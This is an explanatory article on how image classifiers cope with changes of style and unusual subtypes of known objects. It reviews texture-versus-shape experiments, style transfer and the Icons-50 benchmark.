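# Surface variation robustness: how image classifiers handle new styles, renditions and unusual instances of known objects

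## How a change of surface differs from a corrupted image

Surface variation robustness is an image classifier's ability to keep recognising a kind of object when the object's appearance changes but the picture stays clear. A person who knows strawberries from photographs will recognise one in embroidery or in a cartoon, but classifiers that do very well on photographs often fail on such pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, proposed the first benchmark for this ability, along with one for a more familiar weakness, the loss of accuracy on noisy or blurred photographs. The two weaknesses are easy to confuse because both appear as a lower score on a test set.

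### Classifiers, ImageNet and accuracy

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image, scores every label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. Developers train it on a large set of labelled images rather than writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the right labels tend to score highest. The classifier's answers therefore depend heavily on the choice of training images, which in most of this research come from ImageNet.

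The full ImageNet collection holds about 14 million pictures in some 22,000 categories. Researchers mostly use a 1,000-class subset from an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. From 2012 on, this subset had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers collected candidate images from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check them. They asked the workers for "photos only, no painting, no drawings" (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020, *The Many Faces of Robustness*). The training set therefore contains between 732 and 1,300 pictures of each class, nearly all of them photographs.

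Some renditions (depictions other than ordinary photographs) were included anyway. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and tagged the toys, drawings and other stylised objects in it. Of the 31,448 images they gave a single label, 410 have the rendition tag and no other. All ten models they tested were less accurate on those 410 than on the single-label images as a group, by 1.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The smallest gap amounts to five or six images and could be chance, while the largest amounts to about forty.

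Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring. The competition used top-5 accuracy because each image has only one official label. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, nothing in the image indicates which fruit the classifier should name. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Papers still report top-1 accuracy most often. The best model in the comparison by Volkov and colleagues reaches 91.3% on the original labels, about 12% of which they judge to be wrong. None of these figures is a good measure of how well classifiers handle drawings, since the test images come from the same kind of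 source as the training images.

Most of the networks behind the scores are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. Later layers apply more filters to these maps, which shrink from layer to layer, so a filter deep in the network covers a large part of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses attention, an operation that lets every layer combine information from any two patches, however far apart.

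A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is used on. The term is broad. Hendrycks and colleagues built one test in which the only shift was the location of the shopfronts, from North America to France, and others in which it was the year or the camera. Blur, which is a corruption, and embroidery, which is a change of surface, are both distribution shifts too, so the term alone does not separate them.

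### One strawberry, four ways

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that corruptions "degrade the entirety of an image", while surface variations "cleanly alter the surface of an object" and leave the basic structure of its class alone. They name two forms of surface variation. Style variation changes how an object is depicted. Subtype variation changes the kind of object within a broad class, as when a classifier trained on other birds is shown a duck. They tested robustness to both with Icons-50, a collection of icons from technology companies.

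A sharp photograph of a ripe strawberry shows a tapering outline, a cap of pointed green leaves, glossy red skin and pale seeds at fairly even spacing.

Blurring a photograph of a strawberry replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so the seeds fade into the red and the leaf tips become rounded. This detail can't be recovered from the blurred image alone, because many different sharp photographs would give almost the same result. A light blur preserves the outline and colour, but a heavy one leaves a red patch that could be mistaken for a tomato. The plate under the fruit is blurred just as much.

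When only the surface changes, the image itself can stay perfectly sharp. A picture of an embroidered strawberry can show every stitch. Parallel threads replace the gloss and yellow knots replace the seeds, so at close range almost nothing matches a photograph of a real strawberry. The outline, the leaf cap and the scatter of seeds over red remain. The picture lacks information about real strawberry skin, but nobody needs that to name the object.

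The last case is a pineberry, a white strawberry with red seeds. This is again an ordinary photograph, with no loss of detail. The pineberry has the same outline, leaves and dimpled skin as a red strawberry, but different colours. A classifier that learned "strawberry" from red fruit will label it correctly only if it learned features besides redness.

Results on surface variation are also harder to interpret than results on corruption. A blur is applied to an existing photograph, so an experimenter can vary its strength and compare a classifier's answers on the same picture before and after. An embroidery is made separately and has no unaltered version. A test of embroideries against photographs therefore compares different pictures, and one set may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the change of surface.

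ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark in the 2018 paper, applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. The types are drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. Networks tested on the benchmark should not be trained on these corruptions. For each type, a network's score is its total error over the five severities divided by the total for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition. ResNet-50, a later standard convolutional network, averages 76.7%, or about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. But its error on clean images is also much lower, 23.9% against 43.5%. Counting only the extra errors that corruption causes, ResNet-50 scores 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

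Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether computer-generated blur is a good guide to real blur, using 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and found that results on the synthetic corruptions correlate with results on these photographs. A few of the 15 corruption types fit the definition only loosely. Brightening a photograph often leaves it clear, and the "elastic" corruption stretches small regions, which bends contours more than it hides them.

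### Adversarial changes, viewpoint and background

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a particular classifier fail. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the conference version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark paper (2019), defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions that occur in practice, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst change within a small budget. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Surface variation differs from adversarial perturbation even more than corruption does. An adversarial image of a strawberry usually looks to a person just like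 the original photograph, while an embroidered strawberry looks obviously different from any photograph but is still easy to recognize.

Embroidery changes an object's texture but keeps its outline, and a change of viewpoint does roughly the reverse. A strawberry seen from below, or half hidden by a leaf, keeps its skin but loses its usual outline. Hendrycks and colleagues built a test from clothing photographs in which they varied size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom, because these changes don't affect texture.

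Changing the background is different again, because the object itself stays the same. Classifiers also use an object's surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cropped validation images tightly around every labelled object, their best model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. That drop exaggerates the effect of context, since many of the crops show small, secondary objects. With only the largest object in each image, accuracy fell by 10.8 points, which is still enough to call for care when interpreting results on renditions. An embroidered strawberry sits on cloth rather than among leaves or in a bowl, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from the missing surroundings.

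### Texture, shape and style transfer

Explanations of why classifiers fail on renditions usually involve texture and shape. A texture is a repeating local pattern, such as fur, gravel or the seeded skin of a strawberry, whose statistics are much the same across a region of the image. Shape depends on where things are in the image. Global shape is the overall outline and arrangement of an object, and local shape is the contours of its smaller parts, such as a leaf tip. A formula can describe texture well, but shape is hard to describe this way.

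It comes from Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They reasoned that since a texture is the same everywhere, a description of it should throw away position. They passed an image through VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects, and recorded for each pair of filters in a layer how far the two respond in the same places. If Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k, the entry for filters i and j is

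Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

and the full table of entries is the layer's Gram matrix. Suppose one filter responds to pale dots and another to red, and that at four positions their responses are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 0. Multiplying position by position and adding gives 2. If the four positions change places, each taking both responses along, the sum is still 2. The entry records that pale dots occur on red, and nothing about where.

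Gatys and his co-authors then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a source image. For natural textures, the result was almost indistinguishable from the original, although the method worked less well on very regular structures such as brick walls. When the source was an ordinary photograph, the output kept local pieces of the scene but scrambled their arrangement. Matching more layers preserved larger pieces, because filters in higher layers cover more of the image. A Gram matrix can therefore capture some local shape, so "texture" in this technical sense includes more than it does in everyday use.

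*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) uses the same matrix for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture.

1. They pass the photograph through VGG-19 and store the feature maps of one fairly high layer. These are the content features. They fix which objects are present and how they are arranged, but not the exact pixels.
2. They pass the painting through the same network and store the Gram matrices of five layers, from low to high, as the record of style.
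3. They start from an image of white noise and compute two distances, one between its feature maps and the photograph's, the other between its Gram matrices and the painting's.
4. They add the two distances with chosen weights, work out how each pixel should change to reduce the sum, change the pixels a little, and repeat. The network itself stays fixed.

In a well-known example of style transfer, a photograph of the riverfront at Tübingen keeps its houses but takes on the colours and brushwork of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Usually no image can perfectly match both the content of the photograph and the style of the painting, so the result depends on how much weight each is given. With a strong emphasis on style, hardly any of the photograph's content remains.

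*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) shows that matching Gram matrices is one way to align two distributions of filter responses, and that other ways also transfer style reasonably well. Adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a faster method introduced the same year by Xun Huang and Serge Belongie, uses only the mean and standard deviation of each feature map. For each feature map of the photograph, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by the standard deviation of the corresponding map of the style image and adds that map's mean. A second network, trained once beforehand, turns the altered maps back into a picture. This takes a single pass instead of many rounds of pixel adjustment, which makes it practical to restyle a whole dataset.

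### Cases that strain the distinction

A line drawing loses information, as a heavily blurred photograph does, because it removes texture, colour, gloss and shading. It still counts as a surface variation under the 2018 definition because what remains is sharp and is enough to name the object. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

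Whether a change of surface removes information a classifier needs depends on the list of classes. ImageNet includes hay, which has little structure apart from its texture. It also has separate classes for Norwich and Norfolk terriers, and a sketch can keep enough detail for a classifier to answer "dog" but not "Norwich terrier". Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in ImageNet-R, their set of renditions, partly because annotators would have struggled to tell drawings of these two breeds apart.

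Algorithmic stylization is harder to classify as a change of surface or a corruption. In an appendix, Hendrycks and Dietterich present it as a synthetic test of style robustness, but they run it like a corruption. They apply the Huang and Belongie method to the ImageNet validation images at five severities, and the higher severities preserve less of the content. ResNet-50's error on these images was 92% of AlexNet's, compared with an average of 76.7% on ImageNet-C, and was worse than its score on any of the 15 corruptions there. They took this as further evidence that classifiers cope badly with surface variation. That may be right, but some of the errors presumably come from images in which little of the object was left to recognise. The average over five severities mixes lightly stylized photographs, which keep their contours and are close to paintings of the same scenes, with heavily stylized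 ones, which are closer to corrupted photographs.

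## Early signs that networks rely on surface statistics, 2014 to 2018

By the mid-2010s, most researchers assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape. On this view, early layers respond to edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers detect "objects as combinations of these parts", according to a 2015 review quoted in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). A smaller, more scattered body of work suggested that local patterns such as fur or brickwork are enough to assign most labels, and that a network may retain little information about how the parts fit together. Researchers could not distinguish between the two views by measuring accuracy on ordinary photographs, because a cat's outline and its fur nearly always appear together, so they tested networks on pictures with one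 of these cues missing or altered.

### Evidence that networks learn shape

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) made the fullest case that networks use shape, in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They took 61 everyday objects from a standard set of coloured line drawings and added greyscale and silhouette versions. Three networks trained on ImageNet labelled about 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. The best of them, GoogLeNet, did as well as people who saw each drawing for a tenth of a second. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points in greyscale and by about 30 more for silhouettes. People also did considerably worse on silhouettes, but better than the networks. A black silhouette has no texture, so the networks' correct answers must have come largely from its contour.

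Kubilius and his co-authors also compared the networks' internal responses with human judgements of similarity. One test used nine invented shapes. People group these shapes by character (spiky, smooth or cube-like), while a pixel-by-pixel comparison groups them by overall proportions. The networks' upper layers mostly grouped them as people do. The researchers concluded that networks "genuinely learn some abstract shape representations". However, some errors on silhouettes were odd, such as labelling a lion "whistle". They suggested that lions in training photographs always stand in savannah, so a network might rely too much on the grass.

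Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a test from research on how children learn words. Children usually extend a new name for an object to things of the same shape, rather than the same colour, texture or size. In the version for networks, each trial has a probe image and two candidates, one matching the probe's shape and the other its colour. For a silver tuning fork, the candidates are a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The probe receives the label of whichever candidate is closer to it in the last-layer features of Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The shape match was closer in 68% of trials on images from a psychology laboratory and 97% on images from the web.

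The preference for shape also varied between networks of the same design. Ritter and his co-authors trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting values. All reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their preference for shape on the laboratory images varied around a mean of 63%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The test also compared shape only with colour, not with texture. A black tuning fork and a silver one have the same smooth metal surface and prongs, as well as the same outline, so a network that ignored colour and relied on small pieces of contour would still be counted as preferring shape.

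### Paintings and sketches

People trying to search art collections by computer had meanwhile found that methods developed on photographs worked poorly on paintings. In *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015) used the title phrase for the task of recognising an object whether it is photographed, painted or drawn. They reported two 2014 results by Crowley and Zisserman. In the first, a search for 11 kinds of object in paintings had a precision of 0.98 among the top five results when the training images were paintings, and 0.66 when they were photographs. In the second, which used a deep network, the success rate over ten classes never exceeded 55%.

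Cai and colleagues built their own benchmark of 50 classes, each about half photographs and half artworks. They extracted features from the images using a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on those features with 30 images per class. A classifier trained on photographs correctly labeled 97% of other photographs but only 73% of artworks. A classifier trained on artworks scored 89% on other artworks, so 8 points of the 24-point drop reflect how varied art is, and the other 16 come from training on photographs instead of art.

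Some older methods lost much more accuracy than the network, and one lost almost none. A method that counts local patterns and keeps only a rough record of their positions fell from 84% on photographs to 44% on art. A method that represents an object as eight parts and the distances between them fell from 85% to 83%. Cai and colleagues took this as evidence that the arrangement of parts changes less than their appearance when an object is depicted differently. However, their parts method was built for this problem, and its success doesn't show which cues the network was using.

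Ballester and Araujo (2016), in *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, found both networks "largely unable to recognize abstract sketches" that people recognise easily, though results varied considerably by class. Yet GoogLeNet matched people on the colour drawings used by Kubilius and colleagues, so a network's success on one kind of drawing is a poor guide to its success on another. Much of the difference is probably due to the colour and shading inside the lines of those drawings, which sketches lack.

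### Classifying from Gram matrices

The results on art show that networks have trouble when familiar surfaces are missing. Gatys and colleagues instead tested how well a network's features identify an object when their positions are missing. They computed VGG-19's Gram matrices, which discard those positions, for every ImageNet training image. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's matrices to predict the object's class. The classifier for the last pooling layer reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on the validation images, less than one point below the complete network's 88.6%.

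This result is weak evidence that arrangement is unimportant, because it comes from the last pooling layer. The layer sizes of VGG-19 imply that one response there can depend on a window 268 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel images in the test. A single response could therefore encode the layout of a whole object, and a Gram matrix would preserve that information. The same kind of classifier did much worse at lower layers, where the windows are small. A fairer test limits the window size, as networks called BagNets did in 2019.

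Images that have lost their overall layout, such as the scrambled photographs that Gatys and his co-authors synthesised, are more informative. Geirhos and colleagues cite later work by Gatys's group, from 2017, as showing that networks still classify such images "perfectly well". A network therefore doesn't need a correct overall shape to produce a correct label. This result doesn't show how much weight networks give to shape when it is present, and the scrambled images can keep fairly large pieces of an object, such as a face or a wheel.

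### Jo and Bengio's filtered photographs

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked why networks score very well on new photographs but fail on adversarial images, which is odd if they have learned what the objects are. They proposed that training and test photographs share many superficial statistics, so a network could do well on the test by learning those statistics and little about the objects. To test this, they needed images with different statistics that people would recognise as easily as the originals.

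They made these images with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Widely spaced stripes, or low frequencies, account for broad areas of light and dark, and closely spaced stripes account for fine detail. In natural photographs the power of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so the coarse waves hold most of the energy. An experimenter can therefore delete many of the fine ones and still have a recognisable object. If F is the transform, X the image and M a mask of ones and zeros, the filtered image is

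X′ = F⁻¹(F(X) ∘ M)

where ∘ multiplies the coefficient of each wave by the matching entry in the mask. A one keeps the wave and a zero deletes it. The inverse transform F⁻¹ then turns what is left back into pixels.

Jo and Bengio used two masks. The radial mask softens the image by keeping only the coefficients of waves below a cut-off frequency. It keeps a little over a third of the coefficients for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square, and about 6% for SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The random mask deletes each coefficient with probability 0.1, regardless of frequency. Jo and Bengio drew this mask once and applied it to every image. The filtered images have visible artefacts, and some random masks shift the colours.

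They then trained networks of 92 and 200 layers, each on one version of the training images, and tested every network on all three versions of the test images. These are the error rates of the 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between a network's highest and lowest test error rates.

| Training images | Unfiltered test | Radial test | Random test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
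| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 18.2 |
| Radial | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% | 10.7 |
| Random | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% | 28.3 |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.9 |

A network trained on ordinary photographs got 23.4% of the radially filtered images wrong (first row), while a network trained on filtered images got only 7.1% of them wrong (second row). The filter therefore left nearly all the information needed to classify the images. The second network was also almost as accurate as the first on ordinary photographs. Fine detail evidently adds little to the accuracy a network can reach on CIFAR-10, but a network trained on images with fine detail comes to depend on it.

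On SVHN the pattern was similar but the gaps were smaller, at 6.4 points after training on unfiltered images and 7.9 points after training on randomly filtered ones. Extra depth hardly helped. On CIFAR-10, the gap after ordinary training was 20.2 points for the 92-layer network and 18.2 points for the 200-layer one, and the largest gap was about 28 points for both.

Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10. Jo and Bengio doubted that this had taught the network anything deeper about objects. They compared it to adversarial training, which protects a network against the attacks it was trained on but may leave it vulnerable to others. Their doubt is plausible, but the experiment doesn't directly support it because they didn't test the retrained network on a fourth kind of filter.

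The "surface" in their title refers to the statistics of the image, not the surface of an object. The radial filter effectively blurs the image, so the largest gaps reflect something closer to corruption than to surface variation. To show that people can still recognise the filtered objects, they provide example pictures but no measurement of human accuracy. The experiment does show convincingly that high accuracy on photographs can depend on image statistics that the task doesn't require, but it doesn't settle whether those statistics amount to texture, in the sense of fur or bark.

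### Swapped surfaces, outlines and silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface of a different object, so that a teapot, for example, had the dimpled skin of a golf ball. They then ran the images through VGG-19. The network's top label matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31.

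Of the two candidate labels, the texture label had the higher probability in 23 of the 40 images. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that a sofa can have almost any upholstery while a leopard's fur varies little, so training may give texture less weight for man-made objects. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a 2023 follow-up, says the networks in this experiment classified by texture, which is a stronger claim than the counts support.

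Removing the usual surface altogether produced worse results. VGG-19's top label was wrong for all 20 photographs of glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings, and the right label was in its top five for only two images in each set. "Envelope" was in the top five for 19 of the outlines, probably because training photographs of white envelopes also show thin black marks on white. The right label was in the top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only seven when the silhouettes were white on black.

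The errors on silhouettes led Baker and colleagues to separate local shape from global shape. VGG-19 labelled a simplified, straight-edged bear as a warplane or a couch, which have straight edges but don't look like a bear overall. To test the idea, they took six silhouettes that the network had classified correctly and made two versions of each. In one they cut up the object and rearranged the parts, and in the other they kept the overall outline but gave it a saw-toothed edge. The right label stayed in the network's top five for five of the six scrambled objects and none of the saw-toothed ones. People given one second to look, by contrast, identified 23% of the scrambled objects and 92% of the saw-toothed ones.

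Six images is a very small set, and the scoring favoured the network, which was allowed five labels from a fixed list while each person wrote one answer. The saw-toothed edge also adds a misleading cue. Several of the wrong labels were curly-haired dogs, so the filters may have responded to the teeth as they would to fur, and the errors may not be due only to the loss of smooth contours. Still, the network's success on scrambled objects is hard to explain if it needed the whole outline. The experiment also complicates the choice between shape and texture, because the local contours that VGG-19 seems to have used are a kind of shape.

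### Negatives, and the problem of unfamiliar pictures

A white silhouette on black is the negative of a black one on white, and networks had already been found to struggle with negatives. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, replaced every colour value x, from 0 to 1, with 1 − x. Their network's accuracy on German traffic signs fell from 98.5% to 12.7%, while the accuracy of ten people who could refer to a chart of the signs fell from 98.5% to 97.3%. Jo and Bengio cited older experiments to object that people also find negatives harder to recognise, although the effect was clearly small for traffic signs. A negative keeps all the contours of the original, and it keeps the texture pattern with light and dark exchanged. The failure therefore shows that the network depended on colour and brightness, but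 provides little evidence about whether it relied more on shape or texture.

A second paper by the same group, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), bears more directly on why networks fail. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 79.7% of ordinary images correctly, but only 38.7% of negatives. The researchers then added negatives of nine of the ten classes to the training images and tested the network on negatives of the tenth. Averaged over the choice of missing class, accuracy was 75.8%, so training on negatives of other classes was usually enough for the network to classify, say, a negative horse. This worked only with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the responses inside a network during training. Without it, accuracy on the missing class was 15.6%.

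So at least some of the original failure came from unfamiliarity with negatives. The same may be true of art and sketches. In the benchmark by Cai and colleagues, 30 artworks per class raised accuracy on art from 73% to 89%, even though the features still came from a network trained on photographs. Those features therefore probably captured something useful about painted objects. *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* (2019) nevertheless attributes most of the problem to the features, and argues that better ways of comparing them would not solve it. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2016) report in *Sketch-a-Net* that a network designed for freehand sketches was significantly more accurate than people, so convolutional networks can evidently learn to classify pictures that have no colour or texture.

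The evidence from sketches up to 2018 does not settle whether networks trained on photographs rely on texture or shape. A network that relies on texture will fail on an outline drawing because the texture is gone. But Baker and colleagues point out that a network that relies on shape could also fail, if it finds shape from the edge where one surface meets another. An outline drawing has no such edge, because the paper is the same on both sides of the line. Poor accuracy on sketches therefore fits both accounts. So does the improvement after training on sketches, which shows what a network can learn from them rather than what it had learned from photographs.

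Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that their own tests with silhouettes and edge drawings were confounded, because such images differ statistically from ordinary photographs. They therefore built cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another and stay closer to the statistics of photographs.

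## Icons-50, the first test of surface variation, 2018

In most of the earlier experiments, networks trained on photographs were tested on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as paintings or silhouettes. In July 2018, a few months before Geirhos and colleagues released their cue-conflict images, Hendrycks and Dietterich instead trained and tested networks on the same kind of picture. All the images in their dataset, Icons-50, are icons, and between training and testing the experimenter changes either the company that drew them or the kind of object they show.

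### The icons

Icons-50 contains 10,000 icons in 50 classes, collected from Apple, Samsung, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other technology companies. Many are emoji from a shared list, which each company draws in its own style. Apple's are fairly realistic, while Microsoft's are flat, with thick black outlines. Classes average 200 icons, about three times the average in the two logo collections that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite for comparison.

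Some classes are ordinary objects, such as birds, boats, footwear and umbrellas. Others are activities (cartwheeling, water polo) or symbols (arrows, numbers, the prohibition sign). The idea of surface variation suits the objects better than the symbols. A duck and an owl both have a beak, wings and a similar build, but a 4 and a 7 have no common structure that makes them numbers.

Cai and colleagues tested style variation in 2015, three years before Icons-50, which Hendrycks and Dietterich believed was the first benchmark for surface variation. Icons-50 added a separate test for unfamiliar subtypes.

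### The two protocols

For the style test, Hendrycks and Dietterich chose Microsoft as the unfamiliar company, because its icons appear in all 50 classes.

1. They removed every Microsoft icon from the training set.
2. They shrank the icons to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a network on the other companies' icons for 50 passes, adding mirrored and cropped copies.
3. They ran the trained network on the Microsoft icons and recorded its accuracy.

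The subtype test left 50 subtypes, such as the ducks in the bird class, out of the training set. The network learned to predict the broad class from the remaining subtypes and was then tested on the missing ones, so labeling a duck "bird" counted as correct. Every class kept some subtypes for training. Random guessing would score 2% on either test.

They trained three small convolutional networks: a 20-layer ResNet, a 40-layer DenseNet and a 29-layer ResNeXt. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to its output. A DenseNet passes each layer's feature maps to all later layers in the same block. A ResNeXt splits each block into parallel branches and sums their outputs. The middle column of this table gives the results of a control experiment on familiar styles.

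| Network | Unfamiliar style (Microsoft) | Familiar styles (control) | Unfamiliar subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 58.3% | 97.2% | 57.5% |
| DenseNet | 48.5% | 97.3% | 58.7% |
| ResNeXt | 51.8% | 98.0% | 60.0% |

The control tests whether 10,000 icons are too few to learn 50 classes. Some icons exist in several versions. Google, for example, redrew its football icon for successive releases of Android. Hendrycks and Dietterich kept one version of each such icon out of training and tested the networks on it. The ResNet got only 2.8% of these icons wrong, compared with 41.7% of the Microsoft icons. If the networks had lacked the data to learn the classes, they should have done badly on both sets.

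So the training set had enough icons, but it may have had too few styles. It covered only a handful of companies, which gives a network little opportunity to learn which features of a drawing vary from one artist to another. The control is also an easy test, because two versions of Google's football may be nearly identical, and a network could label the second by memorizing the first. The gap of roughly 40 to 50 points therefore reflects both the unfamiliar style and the absence of near-copies in the training set.

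The ResNet did best on the unfamiliar style and worst on the unfamiliar subtypes. Hendrycks and Dietterich took this as a sign that the two tests measure different abilities. The ranking of the networks is weak evidence for this, because their subtype scores differ by only 2.5 points and only one figure is reported for each network. The two remedies Hendrycks and Dietterich tried are better evidence.

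### Two remedies

The first remedy was a multi-scale dense network, or MSDNet. It processes coarse and fine versions of the image side by side from the early layers, so it has access to the overall structure sooner than a network that builds up a view of the whole image gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that this helps when the style changes but the structure doesn't. The MSDNet scored 65.1% on the Microsoft icons, compared with 48.5% for the DenseNet, the most similar of the other networks.

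The two networks differed by less than one point on unfamiliar subtypes. That is consistent with the proposed explanation, because a duck differs from an owl in outline as well as in surface, so processing the outline earlier may not help much. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because an MSDNet differs from a DenseNet in other ways and Hendrycks and Dietterich didn't test one without the coarse pathway.

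The second remedy, Shake-Shake regularization, multiplies the outputs of a network's parallel branches by random weights at each training step, so the later layers can't rely on any one branch contributing a fixed amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that this prepares the network for unusual internal responses, such as those an unfamiliar style might produce. The ResNeXt's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 76.0% on the Microsoft icons and from 60.0% to 63.6% on the unfamiliar subtypes.

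Shake-Shake therefore halved the errors on the unfamiliar style but removed only about a tenth of those on unfamiliar subtypes. The ResNeXt was already at 98.0% in the control, so a general improvement in classifying icons can't explain the 24-point gain on style. The improved network still got about one in four Microsoft icons wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich couldn't test whether Shake-Shake also helps with corruption, because the graphics processors of the time didn't have enough memory to apply it to large images.

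### Unfamiliar subtypes in photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich repeated the subtype test on two sets of photographs. One of them, CIFAR-100, has 20 broad classes with five subtypes each. They removed one, two, three or four subtypes from every broad class and trained a network called a Wide ResNet on the rest. On average across the four settings, the network assigned the wrong broad class to 59.7% of photographs of unfamiliar subtypes, but only 13.2% of photographs of familiar ones.

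Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. In the hardest setting, training includes only one subtype per broad class, so the network gets no examples of what different members of the class have in common. Some broad classes also contain objects that look very different from each other. "Household electrical devices", for instance, includes clocks, keyboards, lamps, telephones and televisions. People can group a telephone with a lamp because they know what the objects are for, but a network trained on images of lamps cannot learn this.

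The other set came from the full ImageNet collection, also called ImageNet-22K. Hendrycks and Dietterich picked 25 broad classes by hand, including birds, fungi, footwear, musical instruments and vehicles. They counted a subtype as seen if it was among the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet subset, and as unseen if it appeared only in the larger collection. This let them use existing classifiers, which had been trained on more than a million photographs but none of the unseen subtypes. They retrained these classifiers to predict the 25 broad classes from the seen subtypes, then compared their accuracy on seen and unseen subtypes.

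All the classifiers tested were noticeably less accurate on unseen subtypes. In the 2019 version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich add that the classifiers stay close to a single trend line when these results are plotted against ordinary ImageNet accuracy. None of the designs was unusually good at recognising unseen subtypes for its ImageNet accuracy.

This is stronger evidence than the icon test because it uses full-sized photographs and large networks, but it has two weaknesses. First, the 2019 version specifies that only the last layer was retrained, so the features still came from training on the original 1,000 classes, which requires a network to tell one kind of bird from another. Second, the unseen categories might be harder to classify for reasons other than unfamiliarity, and there was no comparison with a network trained on them. BREEDS, a later benchmark, addresses the same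 problem with classes chosen more systematically.

### Style transfer scored as a corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored their style-transfer test on ImageNet photographs with the same formula as ImageNet-C. The corruption error of a network f on a corruption c is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

where E(f, c, s) is the network's top-1 error on images with that corruption at severity s, and both sums run over the five severities. A lower score is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

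Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. AlexNet's average error is 82.6% on images blurred as if by frosted glass and 56.5% on brightened images. ResNet-50 scores 89% and 57% on these corruptions, so its own average errors are about 74% and 32%. Without the division, an average over the 15 corruption types would mostly reflect the hardest ones.

ResNet-50's score of 92% on style transfer means it made 8% fewer errors than AlexNet, compared with about 23% fewer on ImageNet-C and 45% fewer on unaltered photographs. So the improvements in network design between 2012 and 2015 helped much less on restyled photographs than on corrupted ones. Like ResNet-50, nearly all the other networks tested scored worse on style transfer than on any single corruption.

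However, the score doesn't show how often ResNet-50 was wrong, and images that no network could recognise push it towards 100%. Suppose AlexNet gets 80% of the recognisable images wrong and ResNet-50 gets 60% wrong. If every image is recognisable, the score is 75%. If six in ten are unrecognisable, the total error rates become 92% and 84%, and the score rises to 91% although neither network has changed. The most heavily stylized images may have had this effect.

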